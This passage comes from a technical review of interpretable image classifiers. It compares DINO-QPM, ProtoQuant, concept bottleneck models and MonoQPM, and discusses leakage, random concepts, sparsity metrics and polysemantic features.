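| Q-SENN's layer on DINOv2 | 85.4 | 93.3 | 86.0 |
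| DINO-QPM | 88.3 | 94.0 | 95.0 |

On the bird images, DINO-QPM beats the linear probe by about as much as accuracy varies between training runs. The probe is also weaker than the one in the original DINOv2 study, which could combine the outputs of several layers. Still, a layer with five equally weighted features per class matches the accuracy of a dense layer with 768 features, and a smaller version with four features per class and 40 in total is just as accurate.

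The ten-point lead over the dense layer on averaged patches is less informative. That model is the first stage of DINO-QPM's own training, so it had neither the sparsity penalties nor the 50 additional passes. Increasing the map penalty raised both accuracy and plausibility, so much of the gain may come from the penalty. Adding layers to the adapter had no measurable effect on the dense model but greatly improved the sparse one, as expected if the adapter has to do the recombining that a binary layer cannot.

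Training is fast because DINOv2's embeddings can be computed once and reused. A pass through the training images takes 6 seconds, compared with 40 seconds for QPM with ResNet-50.

A plausibility of 95 per cent shows that the features respond to the bird, but not that they respond to the right part of it. A "beak" feature that responded only to the tail would score 100 per cent. The widened outline also makes the test easier to pass. A bird covering 4 by 4 patches gets a 6 by 6 mask, which has more than twice the bird's area.

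An ablation shows why plausibility cannot be used to measure faithfulness. The researchers trained a version of DINO-QPM on the CLS token and also ran its adapter on the patches to obtain maps. These maps do not affect the decision, yet they scored 99.2 per cent for plausibility, higher than the maps that do. The researchers acknowledge that high plausibility means less for this version. Their supplement nevertheless lists the plausibility scores under the heading "Faithfulness", confusing the two concepts in the way Jacovi and Goldberg warn against.

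### ProtoQuant's codebook

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) quantises the features instead of the weights. It is a prototype model like PIP-Net. It starts from a trained classifier, freezes the backbone, and replaces the decision layer in two stages.

The first stage learns a codebook, a list of typical patch embeddings called codes, with 3,000 codes for the birds. Training assigns each patch to the code closest to it in direction, measured by cosine similarity, and moves that code towards the patch. Each code ends up near the centre of a group of similar patches, without using class labels. A person can find out what a code stands for by looking at the training patches closest to it.

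The second stage trains a new decision layer. At each position, the model compares the patch with every code and turns the similarities into shares that add up to one:

*share of code m = exp(cos_m / α) / Σ_k exp(cos_k / α)*

The printed formula multiplies by α, but the researchers say that smaller values sharpen the choice, which is true only if the formula divides by α. With α at 0.1, a patch with similarities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to three codes has shares of about 0.95, 0.05 and 0.00. The model then takes each code's largest share anywhere in the image, multiplies it by a non-negative weight for each class, and adds up the products, so each term in the sum comes from a single patch.

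The codebook is discrete, but the activations are continuous. A patch halfway between two codes activates both at intermediate levels, so the reader sees "code 812, at 0.6" rather than a yes or no.

With ConvNeXt-Tiny, a recent convolutional backbone, ProtoQuant classified 87.6 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 88.4 per cent for the original network. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, accuracy fell from 80.85 to 77.86 per cent. These results use the whole codebook, but accuracy drops steeply when each class may use only its highest-weighted codes. The table gives the percentage of birds classified correctly.

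| Codes per class | Codebook unchanged | Codes retrained |
|---|---|---|
| All 3,000 | 87.8 | – |
| 50 | 85.1 | – |
| 10 | 67.2 | 86.1 |
| 5 | 56.1 | 78.2 |

As with the SLDD-Model, a short explanation requires features that have adapted to it. But retraining ProtoQuant's codes to separate species weakens its main advantage, because a code is then no longer guaranteed to stay at the centre of a group of similar patches.

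The patches grouped under each ProtoQuant code are not very uniform. Janusz and colleagues took the ten patches most similar to each code and found that, on average, 47 per cent showed the same annotated part of the bird. PIP-Net reached 92 per cent with a retrained backbone and finer maps, but only 35 per cent on maps as coarse as ProtoQuant's.

ProtoQuant's backbone had probably adapted to the 200 species before it was frozen, because the original network already had a decision layer for them, whereas DINOv2 learned without labels. Freezing also saves less training time than in DINO-QPM, cutting each pass from 22 to 11.5 seconds. ProtoQuant randomly crops and mixes its training images, which probably prevents it from reusing stored embeddings.

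### What each kind of quantisation makes readable

Quantised weights make class descriptions readable. In DINO-QPM, for example, the Brewer's Blackbird shares four of its five features with the Rusty Blackbird. Its fifth feature activates on the beak, which ornithologists also use to tell the two apart.

ProtoQuant quantises features into a vocabulary of codes shared by all classes. Each code comes with a set of example patches, which makes the vocabulary readable. But each class is described by a long list of codes with different weights, so comparing two species means comparing two such lists.

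Binary activations would allow decisions to be expressed as rules. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes NeSyViT, which attaches a layer of on-or-off concepts to a vision transformer's summary token and extracts rules such as "bathroom, if there is no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island". These rules are easy to read, but they cannot be traced to a place in the image because they rely on the summary token. DINO-QPM's features are close to on-or-off, although the method does not enforce this. Its contrastiveness is 100.0 per cent, perhaps because the penalties push inactive features to almost exactly zero.

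### Is the explanation still faithful?

The last step of DINO-QPM is as transparent as in QPM, but the adapter limits what the explanation covers. The adapter has four layers, with 2,048 neurons in each hidden layer, and about 11 million weights, nearly half as many as a complete ResNet-50. Because the adapter produces the features, they explain the new classifier, not how DINOv2 represents birds or how a linear probe would have classified them.

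The claim about location is weaker. The adapter cannot move information between patches, but DINOv2 has already done so, because in a transformer every patch can draw on every other. A patch on the beak may therefore contain information about the whole bird. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang et al., 2025) examined the same version of DINOv2 and found that classification uses patterns that respond everywhere except on the object, so a response in the background can be evidence about the bird. *MonoQPM* (Norrenbrock et al.) also reports that the maps of a QPM built on Swin, another transformer, often localise poorly.

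DINO-QPM's own results also suggest this. One version of DINOv2 has registers, which are extra embeddings where the network can store information about the whole image. Without them, DINOv2 tends to store this information in unimportant patches, and DINO-QPM's accuracy drops from 88.3 to 83.3 per cent and its plausibility from 95.0 to 73.5. The researchers also suspect that a larger DINOv2 gives lower accuracy (86.5 per cent) because its patches contain too little information about the whole image. If so, DINO-QPM needs patches that describe more than their own part of the image, which conflicts with reading each patch as local evidence.

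A direct test would change the pixels outside the highlighted region and see whether the features respond. Janusz and colleagues tested ProtoQuant this way, using changes designed to do as much damage as possible. With a transformer backbone, its accuracy fell only from 85.2 to 84.9 per cent, while the accuracy of InfoDisent, another prototype model on a frozen backbone, fell from 83.7 to 67.2 per cent. ProtoQuant's highlighted regions still moved about as much as those of ProtoViT, an earlier prototype model. The researchers attribute this to the way the regions are drawn, but it could also mean that the evidence was never confined to them. The DINO-QPM study has no comparable test.

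### Sparse and quantised layers on language models

Language models have sparse decision layers and quantised weights, but not yet in the combination that makes QPM readable. Ternary language models restrict every weight to plus, minus or zero to save memory. Georganas, Heinecke and Dubey (2026), in *Breaking the 1.58-bit Barrier for Ternary LLMs*, examined 29 of them and found that at most 51.5 per cent of the weights were zero. At that rate, a neuron with 2,048 inputs would still use about a thousand of them. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the features binary, and extracts ones such as "verbs of visual attention or perception" from a small Llama model. This method describes the model's internal state without changing its decisions.

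The models most similar to those in this field are text classifiers. After the BERT experiments of 2021, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, fitted an elastic-net layer to between 208 and 476 concepts named by ChatGPT and retrained the language model to recognise them. The classifier reached 94.1 per cent accuracy on film reviews, against 94.6 for an ordinary fine-tuned model, and was slightly more accurate than that model on Yelp reviews. Setting a concept's training target to zero in every text outside its class raised accuracy by 3.6 points on average, but this ties each concept to one class and so encourages concepts to act as class detectors.

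Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a detector of AI-written text on Google's Gemma-2-2B. Its features come from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Another language model describes each feature in at most 20 words, then predicts from that description how strongly the feature responds to various texts. The detector uses only features for which these predictions correlate with the real responses at 0.7 or more, and a penalty on the absolute values of the decision layer's weights makes that layer sparse.

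On texts from unfamiliar sources, the best version had an F1 score (which combines missed texts and false alarms) of 92.2 per cent, compared with 75.2 for a conventionally fine-tuned Gemma. The readable features also exposed shortcuts. On academic peer reviews, where every trained detector was nearly perfect, one feature responded to double colons after bold headings. It was active in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people.

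Dugan and colleagues tested the explanations by having a language model rewrite texts to remove one described feature at a time. The effect on the score correlated with the feature's calculated importance at about 0.8 for peer reviews and 0.41 to 0.62 for general texts, so the descriptions are informative but incomplete. In an informal check, about half of them were too broad, for instance naming a word but not the required context. The layer also has no limit such as five features per class, and an explanation lists only the largest contributions, so it can omit part of the sum.

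Other recent work inspects language models without giving them a readable decision layer. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) uses similar features to study a text classifier's errors after training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) studies a network that is sparse throughout. One of its neurons, which responds to verbs such as "said" and "whispered", has 86 non-zero input weights. That is few for a language model, but 17 times as many as QPM allows for an entire class.

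## Concept bottleneck models: sparse layers over named concepts

In Q-SENN, QPM and their successors, the network learns its features first and a person works out afterwards what they mean. In a concept bottleneck model, the designer first lists concepts, such as "red belly" and "crest", and trains the network to score each one. The decision layer receives only these scores, so every term in its sum already has a name. The names help a reader only if each score measures the concept it is named after, and high accuracy is poor evidence of that.

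### Training and correcting the model

In the original design from 2020, every training image needs a label for its class and a yes-or-no label for each concept. One network predicts the concepts, and a decision layer predicts the class from them. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe three ways to train the two parts. In independent training, the decision layer learns from the true concept labels. In sequential training, it learns from the scores of the finished concept network. In joint training, both parts learn together by minimising

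*L = L_class + λL_concept*

where *L_concept* measures the errors in the concepts. A small λ lets the scores drift away from the concept labels if this improves the classification.

The main practical attraction is that a person can correct a concept. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that checks skin for melanoma. If the model detects dots where there are none, a doctor can set "dots" to zero, and the decision layer recomputes its answer without retraining. A user could also overwrite one of QPM's features, but would first have to know what it stands for.

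Concept labels take a lot of work to collect, because a list of 100 concepts requires 100 labels per image. Skirzyński and colleagues reviewed 123 papers, 72 of which used the bird dataset CUB-2011. They describe its labels as noisy, incomplete and partly subjective.

Many newer models therefore get their labels from other networks. The "label-free" LF-CBM asks a language model for concepts that describe each class and uses CLIP to score how well they fit each image. *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) replaces CLIP with Grounding DINO, which draws boxes around whatever a phrase describes. A concept counts as present if Grounding DINO finds it with enough confidence. VLG-CBM drops concepts that Grounding DINO never finds, which should remove non-visual ones such as "loud music". A concept layer on a frozen backbone learns from these labels, and glm-saga then fits a sparse decision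 layer to the concept scores. On the bird images, Grounding DINO found about 97 per cent of the concepts people had marked, but only about 72 per cent of its detections agreed with the human labels.

### Information leakage

Information leakage occurs when a concept's score tells the decision layer more about the class than the concept itself does. Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of cardinals and blue jays. Both species have crests, so the true label for "crest" is always yes. The network, however, gives cardinals a score of 0.95 and jays 0.80, perhaps because it also responds to red feathers. The decision layer can then use the formula

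*y_cardinal − y_jay = 10 × crest − 8.75*

The difference is +0.75 for a cardinal and −0.75 for a jay, so the model classifies every bird correctly even though the concept it uses does not distinguish the two species.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define the amount of leakage as

*I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)*

Here *y* is the class, *c* the true concept labels and *ĉ* the scores, and *H* measures the remaining uncertainty about the class. In the example, two species are equally likely given the true labels, which is one bit of uncertainty. The scores leave no uncertainty, so the leakage is one bit.

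Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If a user sees the jay's crest clearly and raises the crest score from 0.80 to 1, the difference becomes +1.25. The correction is right, but it changes the model's answer from "jay" to "cardinal".

The score in this example may also reveal the colour of the bird's belly. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this "inter-concept leakage", because one concept's score carries information about another. It uses "task leakage" for extra information about the class.

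Lockhart and colleagues repeated an experiment on handwritten digits. Their model scored each digit on only two concepts, "is a 3" and "is a 4", and they removed all 3s and 4s from the data, so the true answer to both was always no. The scores still predicted whether a digit was odd or even with 67.3 per cent accuracy. When the researchers rounded each score to yes or no, accuracy fell to 50.5 per cent, about the same as guessing.

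Rounding the scores quantises the activations, which QPM leaves continuous. It also discards the model's uncertainty, which can be useful when a concept is hard to see. Rounding doesn't fully prevent leakage either. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier evidence that yes-or-no concepts also leak, though less.

### The random-concept argument

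A decision layer can work with concepts that mean nothing. Suppose a backbone computes only two features, *f₁* and *f₂*, and the best logit for some class is 3*f₁* − *f₂*. We replace the features with two arbitrary mixtures, *a = f₁ + f₂* and *b = f₁ − f₂*, and call them "crest" and "bill". Since *a + 2b = 3f₁ − f₂*, a decision layer with weights of 1 and 2 produces the same logit, whatever the mixtures are called.

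Srivastava and colleagues prove the general case. Let *R* be a table of random numbers that turns *d* backbone features into *k* meaningless concepts. If *k* is at least *d*, another table, *R⁺*, almost certainly exists that turns the concepts back into the features. For any ordinary decision layer *W*, a new layer with weights *WR⁺* then gives

*(WR⁺)(Rf) = Wf*

When there are fewer concepts (*k*) than features (*d*), an upper limit on the average squared error is proportional to 1 − *k/d*. For ResNet-50, which has 2,048 features, 1,024 random concepts would halve this limit. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) add in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that fewer than *d* concepts may be enough for a full reconstruction, because a trained network's features tend to vary in far fewer than *d* independent ways.

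The same thing happens in trained models. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) reached over 85 per cent accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes using either random strings such as "yeoxs" or terms from Roman law as concepts. They attribute this to the concept layer and the decision layer both being linear, since two linear steps amount to one. When they made the concept network non-linear, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 percentage points, to around 60 per cent, which is still far above the 1 per cent expected from guessing. The last step of their concept network is still linear, so a dense decision layer can undo it as before.

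### What a sparse layer changes

Each random concept contains a little of every feature, so a class needs weights on nearly all the concepts to recover its combination of features. Five random directions out of 2,048 capture on average only 0.24 per cent of that combination (measured by squared length), and choosing the best five from a large pool raises this to a few per cent. A meaningful concept can point largely in the direction of that combination, so five meaningful concepts may be enough.

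Srivastava and colleagues therefore compare models at the same number of effective concepts:

*NEC = non-zero weights in the decision layer / number of classes*

The Hannover group calls this quantity *n_wc*. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an NEC of 5, followed by the average accuracy over six NEC levels from 5 to 30.

| Dataset and backbone | Random concepts | LF-CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
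| CIFAR-10, CLIP | 67.6 / 77.5 | 84.1 / 85.4 | 88.6 / 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP | 29.5 / 47.2 | 56.5 / 62.2 | 65.7 / 66.5 |
| ImageNet, CLIP | 18.0 / 39.6 | 52.9 / 62.2 | 59.7 / 62.7 |
| Birds, CLIP | 25.4 / 40.1 | 31.4 / 52.7 | 60.4 / 66.0 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.5 / 62.0 | 60.3 / 67.9 | 73.2 / 74.0 |
| Birds, ResNet-18 trained on birds | 68.9 / 73.4 | 53.5 / 69.1 | 75.8 / 75.8 |

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, VLG-CBM is 12 points more accurate on average than a model with random concepts, and 32 points more accurate when each class has only five weights. Sparsity therefore makes it harder to classify accurately with meaningless concepts, but a model with random concepts and five weights per class still classifies two thirds of CIFAR-10 correctly.

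The model in the last row uses only five random concepts per species, yet it classifies 68.9 per cent of the birds correctly and is much more accurate than LF-CBM, whose concepts have real names. This backbone had already learned to separate the 200 species, so its features probably form such tight groups that a few arbitrary measurements can tell the groups apart. A low NEC is therefore weak evidence for the names unless random concepts do badly on the same backbone.

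### Concepts tied to a single class

VLG-CBM's accuracy on the bird images hardly changes with the number of concepts, which is suspicious. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* attributes this to the concept labels. For each training image, Grounding DINO searches only for the concepts that the language model listed for that image's species. If "black mask" is listed for just one species, only photographs of that species can receive the label, so learning the concept is nearly the same as learning the species.

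To test this, the researchers replaced the concepts with phrases such as "bird pizza" and kept everything else the same. VLG-CBM came close to the original network's accuracy with only one or two concepts per decision because its concepts had become class detectors. Limiting NEC cannot prevent this, since NEC counts only the weights. The SLDD-Model and its successors guard against class detectors by limiting the total number of features. When Grounding DINO searched every image for every concept, VLG-CBM's accuracy fell and again depended on sparsity, and real concept names did only slightly better than random words.

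Schmalwasser and colleagues directly tested whether VLG-CBM's concept scores matched their names, using artificial images of coloured and textured shapes for which they knew the true concepts. VLG-CBM's own decision layer classified every image correctly. When they kept the concept scores but replaced that layer with the correct rule for deriving the class from the concepts, accuracy dropped to 4 per cent, compared with 3 per cent expected from guessing. This is an extreme case, because Grounding DINO was trained on natural photographs and detected plain shapes poorly.

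The kind of labelling error matters more than the number of errors. When the researchers gave LF-CBM the true labels but randomly corrupted a quarter of them, the correct rule still reached 98 per cent. Random mistakes largely cancel out in training, whereas consistent ones, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, become part of what the concept detects.

### Counting concepts per decision

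NEC also restricts the vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* objects that images of the same class can look very different. ImageNet's "pineapple" class, for example, includes both pineapples in a field and peeled ones, which may need different concepts.

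The paper therefore proposes the number of contributing concepts (NCC), which counts the concepts that matter to a decision. For each image and class, it takes the product of every concept's score and weight, ignores the sign, and sorts the products from largest to smallest. It then counts how many are needed to reach a share τ of their total, usually 95 per cent:

*NCC = average over images and classes of the smallest n for which (sum of the n largest products) ≥ τ × (sum of all products)*

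Suppose the class "pineapple" has three concepts for a field and three for peeled fruit. For a photograph of a field, the products are 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 for the field concepts and 0.05 for each peeled-fruit concept. The three largest products make up 97 per cent of the total of 4.65. NCC therefore counts three concepts for this photograph, while NEC counts six for the class. If τ is 100 per cent, the two measures are the same.

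The researchers tested NCC on their own model, M-CBM, which uses a sparse autoencoder to split the backbone's features into candidate concepts. GPT-4.1 names each candidate based on images that activate it and images that do not, then labels up to 1,000 images for it. A new concept layer learns from these labels.

| | Birds (200 classes) | Skin lesions (7 classes) | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
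| Accuracy of the original network (%) | 76.7 | 79.4 | 76.2 |
| LF-CBM at an NCC of 5 (%) | 58.1 | 61.4 | 62.2 |
| M-CBM at an NEC of 5 (%) | 72.5 | 69.4 | 71.2 |
| M-CBM at an NCC of 5 (%) | 73.7 | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| M-CBM's concepts in use at an NEC of 5 | 253 | 29 | 2,343 |
| M-CBM's concepts in use at an NCC of 5 | 271 | 47 | 2,572 |

Switching from NEC to NCC adds 3.4 points on the skin lesion dataset and only about one point on the other datasets. This fits the criticism, although the evidence comes from a single dataset with few classes.

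However, the explanation is no longer complete. For a photograph of a bridegroom, M-CBM lists five concepts, such as "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet", and then adds 0.26 for "all 2643 other concepts". This remainder is under 3 per cent of the total, but QPM's list of five features has no remainder. The description of a class can also be much longer than the explanation of a single decision.

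Limiting NCC doesn't remove leakage either. On the bird dataset, M-CBM was more accurate with real concepts than with random words when NCC was between 3 and 5, but about equally accurate with either when NCC was 10 or more. The names stop making a measurable difference as the list gets longer, which is another reason to keep explanations short.

### Arranging the concepts in a tree

*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) arranges classes in a tree and gives each branching point its own small set of concepts. It uses CLIP to group classes with similar images. To classify a photograph of a cat, the model first separates animals from vehicles, then narrows down the kind of animal, and finally separates cats from similar classes such as dogs. It multiplies the probabilities along the path, so 0.98, 0.90 and 0.80 would give "cat" a probability of about 0.71. An ordinary model with all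 its concepts in one list used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" for the same photograph, whereas the tree keeps such concepts in the vehicle branch.

With 60 random phrases from a dictionary, the ordinary model classified 89.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 correctly, and real concepts raised its accuracy only to about 91 per cent. The tree reached 76.5 per cent with random phrases and 91.6 per cent with real concepts. It used about 7 effective concepts per class, compared with 57 in the ordinary model.

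The ordinary models in this comparison had no sparsity penalty, so the result does not show that a tree works better than a sparse layer. In a separate test, Wang and Paschke added an elastic net penalty to the ordinary model, and its accuracy with random phrases generally fell as the penalty grew. The tree's advantage shrinks on larger problems. On 200 ImageNet classes, the tree used 92 effective concepts per class, and its accuracy was 64.9 per cent with random phrases and 70.8 per cent with real concepts.

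### A short list can increase leakage

These results favour few weights per class, but using a short list of concepts for the whole model may increase leakage. In simulations with a known kind of leakage, Makonnen and colleagues generally estimated more leakage with 50 concepts than with 200. They suggest that the smaller bottleneck leaves more room for leakage but also makes leakage harder to estimate accurately. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) also warns that leaving out relevant concepts can greatly increase leakage. For example, if the list lacks "crest", a jointly trained network can improve its accuracy by encoding information about the crest in the score for "red belly".

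A sparse decision layer fitted to finished scores limits how many leaky scores a class can combine, but it cannot remove the hidden information from them. To detect leakage, *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) trains one classifier on the true labels of the concepts least related to the class, and another on the predicted scores of the same concepts. If the scores predict the class much better than the true labels do, they contain information about the class that the concepts themselves do not. This test needs true concept labels, which are usually missing when a vision-language model labelled the data. NEC and NCC need only the trained model and its data, but they measure only how many scores a decision uses, so they do not test for leakage.

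## MonoQPM and what a single feature stands for

QPM's decision layer shows exactly which five features produced a score, but not what those features mean or how the backbone computed them. This is the main objection to all the models in this family. Concept bottleneck models avoid it by starting from named concepts, but leakage can make the names misleading. MonoQPM, which the Hannover group published in November 2026, takes the features of a finished QPM and tests whether each one stands for one thing or several.

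### Polysemanticity and superposition

Two properties of neural networks make their features hard to name. A polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated things, for example to both gulls and sparrows. Superposition means that a network stores more concepts than it has features, by representing each concept as a combination of features. In this invented example, two features store three concepts:

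| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Crest | 1 | 0 |
| Red belly | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Thick bill | −0.5 | −0.87 |

A layer with weights of −0.5 and 0.87 can detect a red belly, because its output is about 1 for a red belly and −0.5 for either of the other two. But neither feature alone stands for a red belly, so someone who examined the features one at a time would not find it.

QPM's layer can't use such a combination, because it can only add a feature or leave it out. Norrenbrock and colleagues conclude that its sparse binary weights rule out superposition in the final features but not polysemanticity, which makes QPM well suited to studying polysemanticity on its own. In *QPM*, they had written more cautiously that the layer "likely prohibits superposition".

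The caution seems justified, since summing features can still single out a concept that has no feature of its own. If one feature responds to "crest or long tail" and another to "crest or red wing", a class that uses both features gets two points for a crest but only one each for a long tail and a red wing. The argument also covers only the 50 final features, and the backbone that computes them can use superposition freely.

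Polysemantic features arise partly because so many classes share each feature, on average 20 bird species or 100 ImageNet classes. Training rewards a feature for being active whenever a photograph shows any of its classes. If those classes have no property in common, the feature can learn to detect a few properties, at least one of which is present in each class. This is easier than learning to recognise 100 classes separately.

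Fine-tuning does little to prevent a single feature from responding to, for example, both gulls and sparrows. On a photograph of a gull, such a feature also raises the sparrows' scores. But the sparrows' other four features stay low, so the error hardly affects the training loss unless a sparrow class already scores close to the correct class.

*QPM* therefore suggests that features may be "locally monosemantic", with a single meaning among similar classes and other meanings elsewhere in the dataset. The Bronzed Cowbird's red-eye feature fits this idea because it is a good guide to eye colour only among similar birds, but the paper describes this as anecdotal evidence. If the idea holds more widely, a feature can support a sound comparison of two similar species even when no single name fits it across the dataset.

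### How MonoQPM splits a feature

MonoQPM leaves the trained network unchanged and examines each feature separately. If 20 bird species share a feature, they have about 600 training photographs in total, and the method uses those that QPM classifies correctly.

ResNet-50, the backbone, repeatedly sets negative values to zero as it processes an image, so a unit is either on or off at each position. MonoQPM starts by recording the share of positions that are on in every internal feature map, ignoring how strong the activations are. This draws on spline theory, which describes a network as dividing the space of possible images into regions. If a feature has two meanings, its photographs should fall into two groups of regions.

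The method uses only the layers up to an automatically chosen depth, because later layers increasingly reflect the final decision. Including the last 30 per cent of the network produced more concepts and worse results.

Next, MonoQPM reduces the long list of shares for each photograph to a single number. Principal component analysis keeps the directions in which the photographs vary most. The number of directions is the participation ratio, rounded down:

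*PR = (Σ σ_i)² / Σ σ_i²*

Here σ_i measures the variation along direction *i*. Values of 4, 4 and 1 give 81 / 33 = 2.45, so the method would keep two directions. Linear discriminant analysis then finds the axis that separates the classes most, relative to the spread within each class. Each photograph's number is its position on this axis.

MonoQPM then looks for clusters on the axis by fitting different numbers of bell curves. It chooses the number *m* with the lowest value of the Bayesian information criterion:

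*BIC(m) = (3m − 1) ln n − 2 ln L*

*L* measures how well the curves fit the *n* photographs, and the first term penalises extra curves. With 600 photographs, each additional curve adds 3 × ln 600, or about 19, so it must improve the fit by more than that. Statisticians regard a difference of 10 in this criterion as very strong evidence, and when MonoQPM splits a feature, the difference is typically about 100.

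Each cluster becomes a concept, and the method reassigns the classes to these concepts. When there are two concepts, it assigns a class to each one to which the class's photographs belong with an average probability of at least 25 per cent. In one published example, a feature splits into a concept for white seabirds and one for sparrows. The Glaucous-winged Gull is assigned only to the seabird concept, while the Parakeet Auklet, with average probabilities of 66 and 34 per cent, is assigned to both.

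The last step changes the logits. For each feature, MonoQPM finds the class with the highest original logit among those that have the feature, and treats that class's concept as the active one. It then gives classes without this concept the value the feature has when it detects nothing.

Suppose the model assigns a photograph logits of 8 for the Western Gull, 7 for another gull and 2.5 for a sparrow, and the shared feature contributes 2.0 of the sparrow's logit. If the feature's value is zero when it is not detected, then without it the sparrow's logit falls to 0.5 and its probability from about 0.3 to 0.04 per cent, while the gulls' logits stay the same.

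This rule never changes the network's top answer, so accuracy stays the same. It also means MonoQPM infers the concept from the answer, so if QPM mistakes a sparrow for a gull, the explanation will use the seabird concept, whatever activated the feature. Norrenbrock and colleagues suggest that a later version could determine the active concept from the internal activity instead.

### A test with birds and cars

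Nobody has a list of the true concepts behind QPM's features, so the researchers created CUBCars, a dataset for which part of the answer is known. It combines the 200 bird species with the 196 kinds of car. The researchers assume that birds and cars share no property except colour, and car colour varies widely within most classes. A feature used for both birds and cars therefore almost certainly has at least two meanings.

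A QPM trained on this dataset generally assigned its features to a mixture of birds and cars. With ResNet-50, both classes came from the same original dataset in an average of 62 per cent of each feature's class pairs. After splitting, every concept contained only birds or only cars, and the same was true with ResNet-34 and Inception-v3.

This is good evidence that QPM can learn polysemantic features and that MonoQPM can separate very different meanings. But birds and cars are easy to tell apart, because MonoQPM records activity across the whole photograph, not just where the feature responds, and a photograph of a bird on a branch differs from one of a car on a road in nearly every respect.

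A harder test would be a feature with one meaning that very different classes share, such as one that responds to the eyes of both seabirds and flycatchers. The two groups differ in shape, plumage and background, so the network's internal activity could form two clusters despite the single meaning. Norrenbrock and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a feature may respond to the eyes of all its birds or to a different property in each group. They cite the two clear clusters as a reason not to rely on visual inspection, but whole-image activity can't show which explanation is right either. MonoQPM does leave some features unsplit, so it doesn't find several meanings in every feature.

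### What smaller prediction sets prove

The main test of MonoQPM is whether the split features are more useful. If a polysemantic feature gives false support to unlikely classes, removing that support should shrink the sets of answers that conformal prediction needs to reach a given coverage. On ImageNet, MonoQPM found an average of 4.9 concepts per feature. At 88 per cent coverage, its sets were 66 per cent the size of QPM's when both used APS, which adds up the probabilities of the more likely classes.

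The table reports fuzziness, a broader measure that is in effect the average number of wrong classes in a set across all possible error rates. THR applies one threshold to the probabilities. The "similarity split" is a simple baseline that divides each feature's classes into an average of two groups, based on how similar their weights were in the original dense network. All results are for ResNet-50.

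| | Birds, APS | Birds, THR | Cars, APS | Cars, THR | ImageNet, APS | ImageNet, THR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QPM | 2.75 | 1.18 | 1.92 | 0.75 | 20.46 | 9.73 |
| Similarity split | 2.00 | 1.13 | 1.39 | 0.71 | 17.03 | 10.20 |
| MonoQPM | 1.97 | 1.03 | 1.47 | 0.69 | 16.45 | 9.33 |
| Dense network | 2.05 | 0.65 | 1.48 | 0.24 | 5.49 | 2.15 |

With APS, the similarity split achieves most of MonoQPM's gain on the birds and ImageNet, and outperforms MonoQPM on the cars. The split only groups similar classes, without using information about what activates a feature, so that a feature stops supporting classes unlike the leading one. This would shrink the sets even if the feature had a single meaning, such as "eye", because a sparrow is an unlikely answer for a photograph of a gull. Smaller APS sets therefore show that features had supported implausible classes, but not that each new concept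 has one meaning.

Norrenbrock and colleagues acknowledge that the baseline's grouping favours predictive performance, but still interpret its success as evidence of polysemanticity. Comparing the baseline with one that splits each feature's classes at random would show how much the choice of groups matters.

The THR results distinguish the methods better. THR sets grow when the correct class loses support, which happens if a split separates that class from the leading one. On ImageNet, the similarity split worsens these sets, while MonoQPM slightly improves them. Part of this advantage may arise because MonoQPM lets a class keep several concepts, which removes less support. Adjusting the network's overall confidence alone improved one kind of set at the expense of the other, so a change in confidence does not fully explain the gain.

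As a separate check, the researchers masked each photograph to show only the region where a feature responded, and compared the regions using DINOv3, a large vision network. The average similarity was 0.28 for bird species sharing a feature in QPM, and 0.39 both for species sharing a concept in MonoQPM and for the similarity split. The concepts are visually more uniform than the original features, but this would be expected of any grouping that puts similar birds together.

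MonoQPM's results also depend on the type of backbone. With a small Swin transformer, whose units do not switch off in the same way, it improved the APS sets but made the THR sets slightly worse.

### When a network's idea of similarity differs from a person's

Research on prototype networks gives another reason to doubt the names people choose for features. Networks such as PIP-Net explain a decision by similarity to learned examples, which works only if images that are similar by the network's measure also look similar to the reader.

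Norrenbrock and colleagues cite two studies that found a gap between how people judge similarity and how models compute it: *This Looks Like That... Does It?* by Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) and *HIVE* by Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022). They also describe a more extreme result from *Birds Look Like Cars* by Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in which a prototype network represented birds using only prototypes of cars. Norrenbrock and colleagues take this to show that such a network can learn an arbitrary similarity measure that makes no sense to people.

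The criticism applies to how people name QPM's features, though not directly to its decision layer, which adds up features and involves no claim that the image resembles an example. Someone who sees five photographs with a highlighted head and calls the feature "crest" assumes that the network groups those heads on the same basis as a person would.

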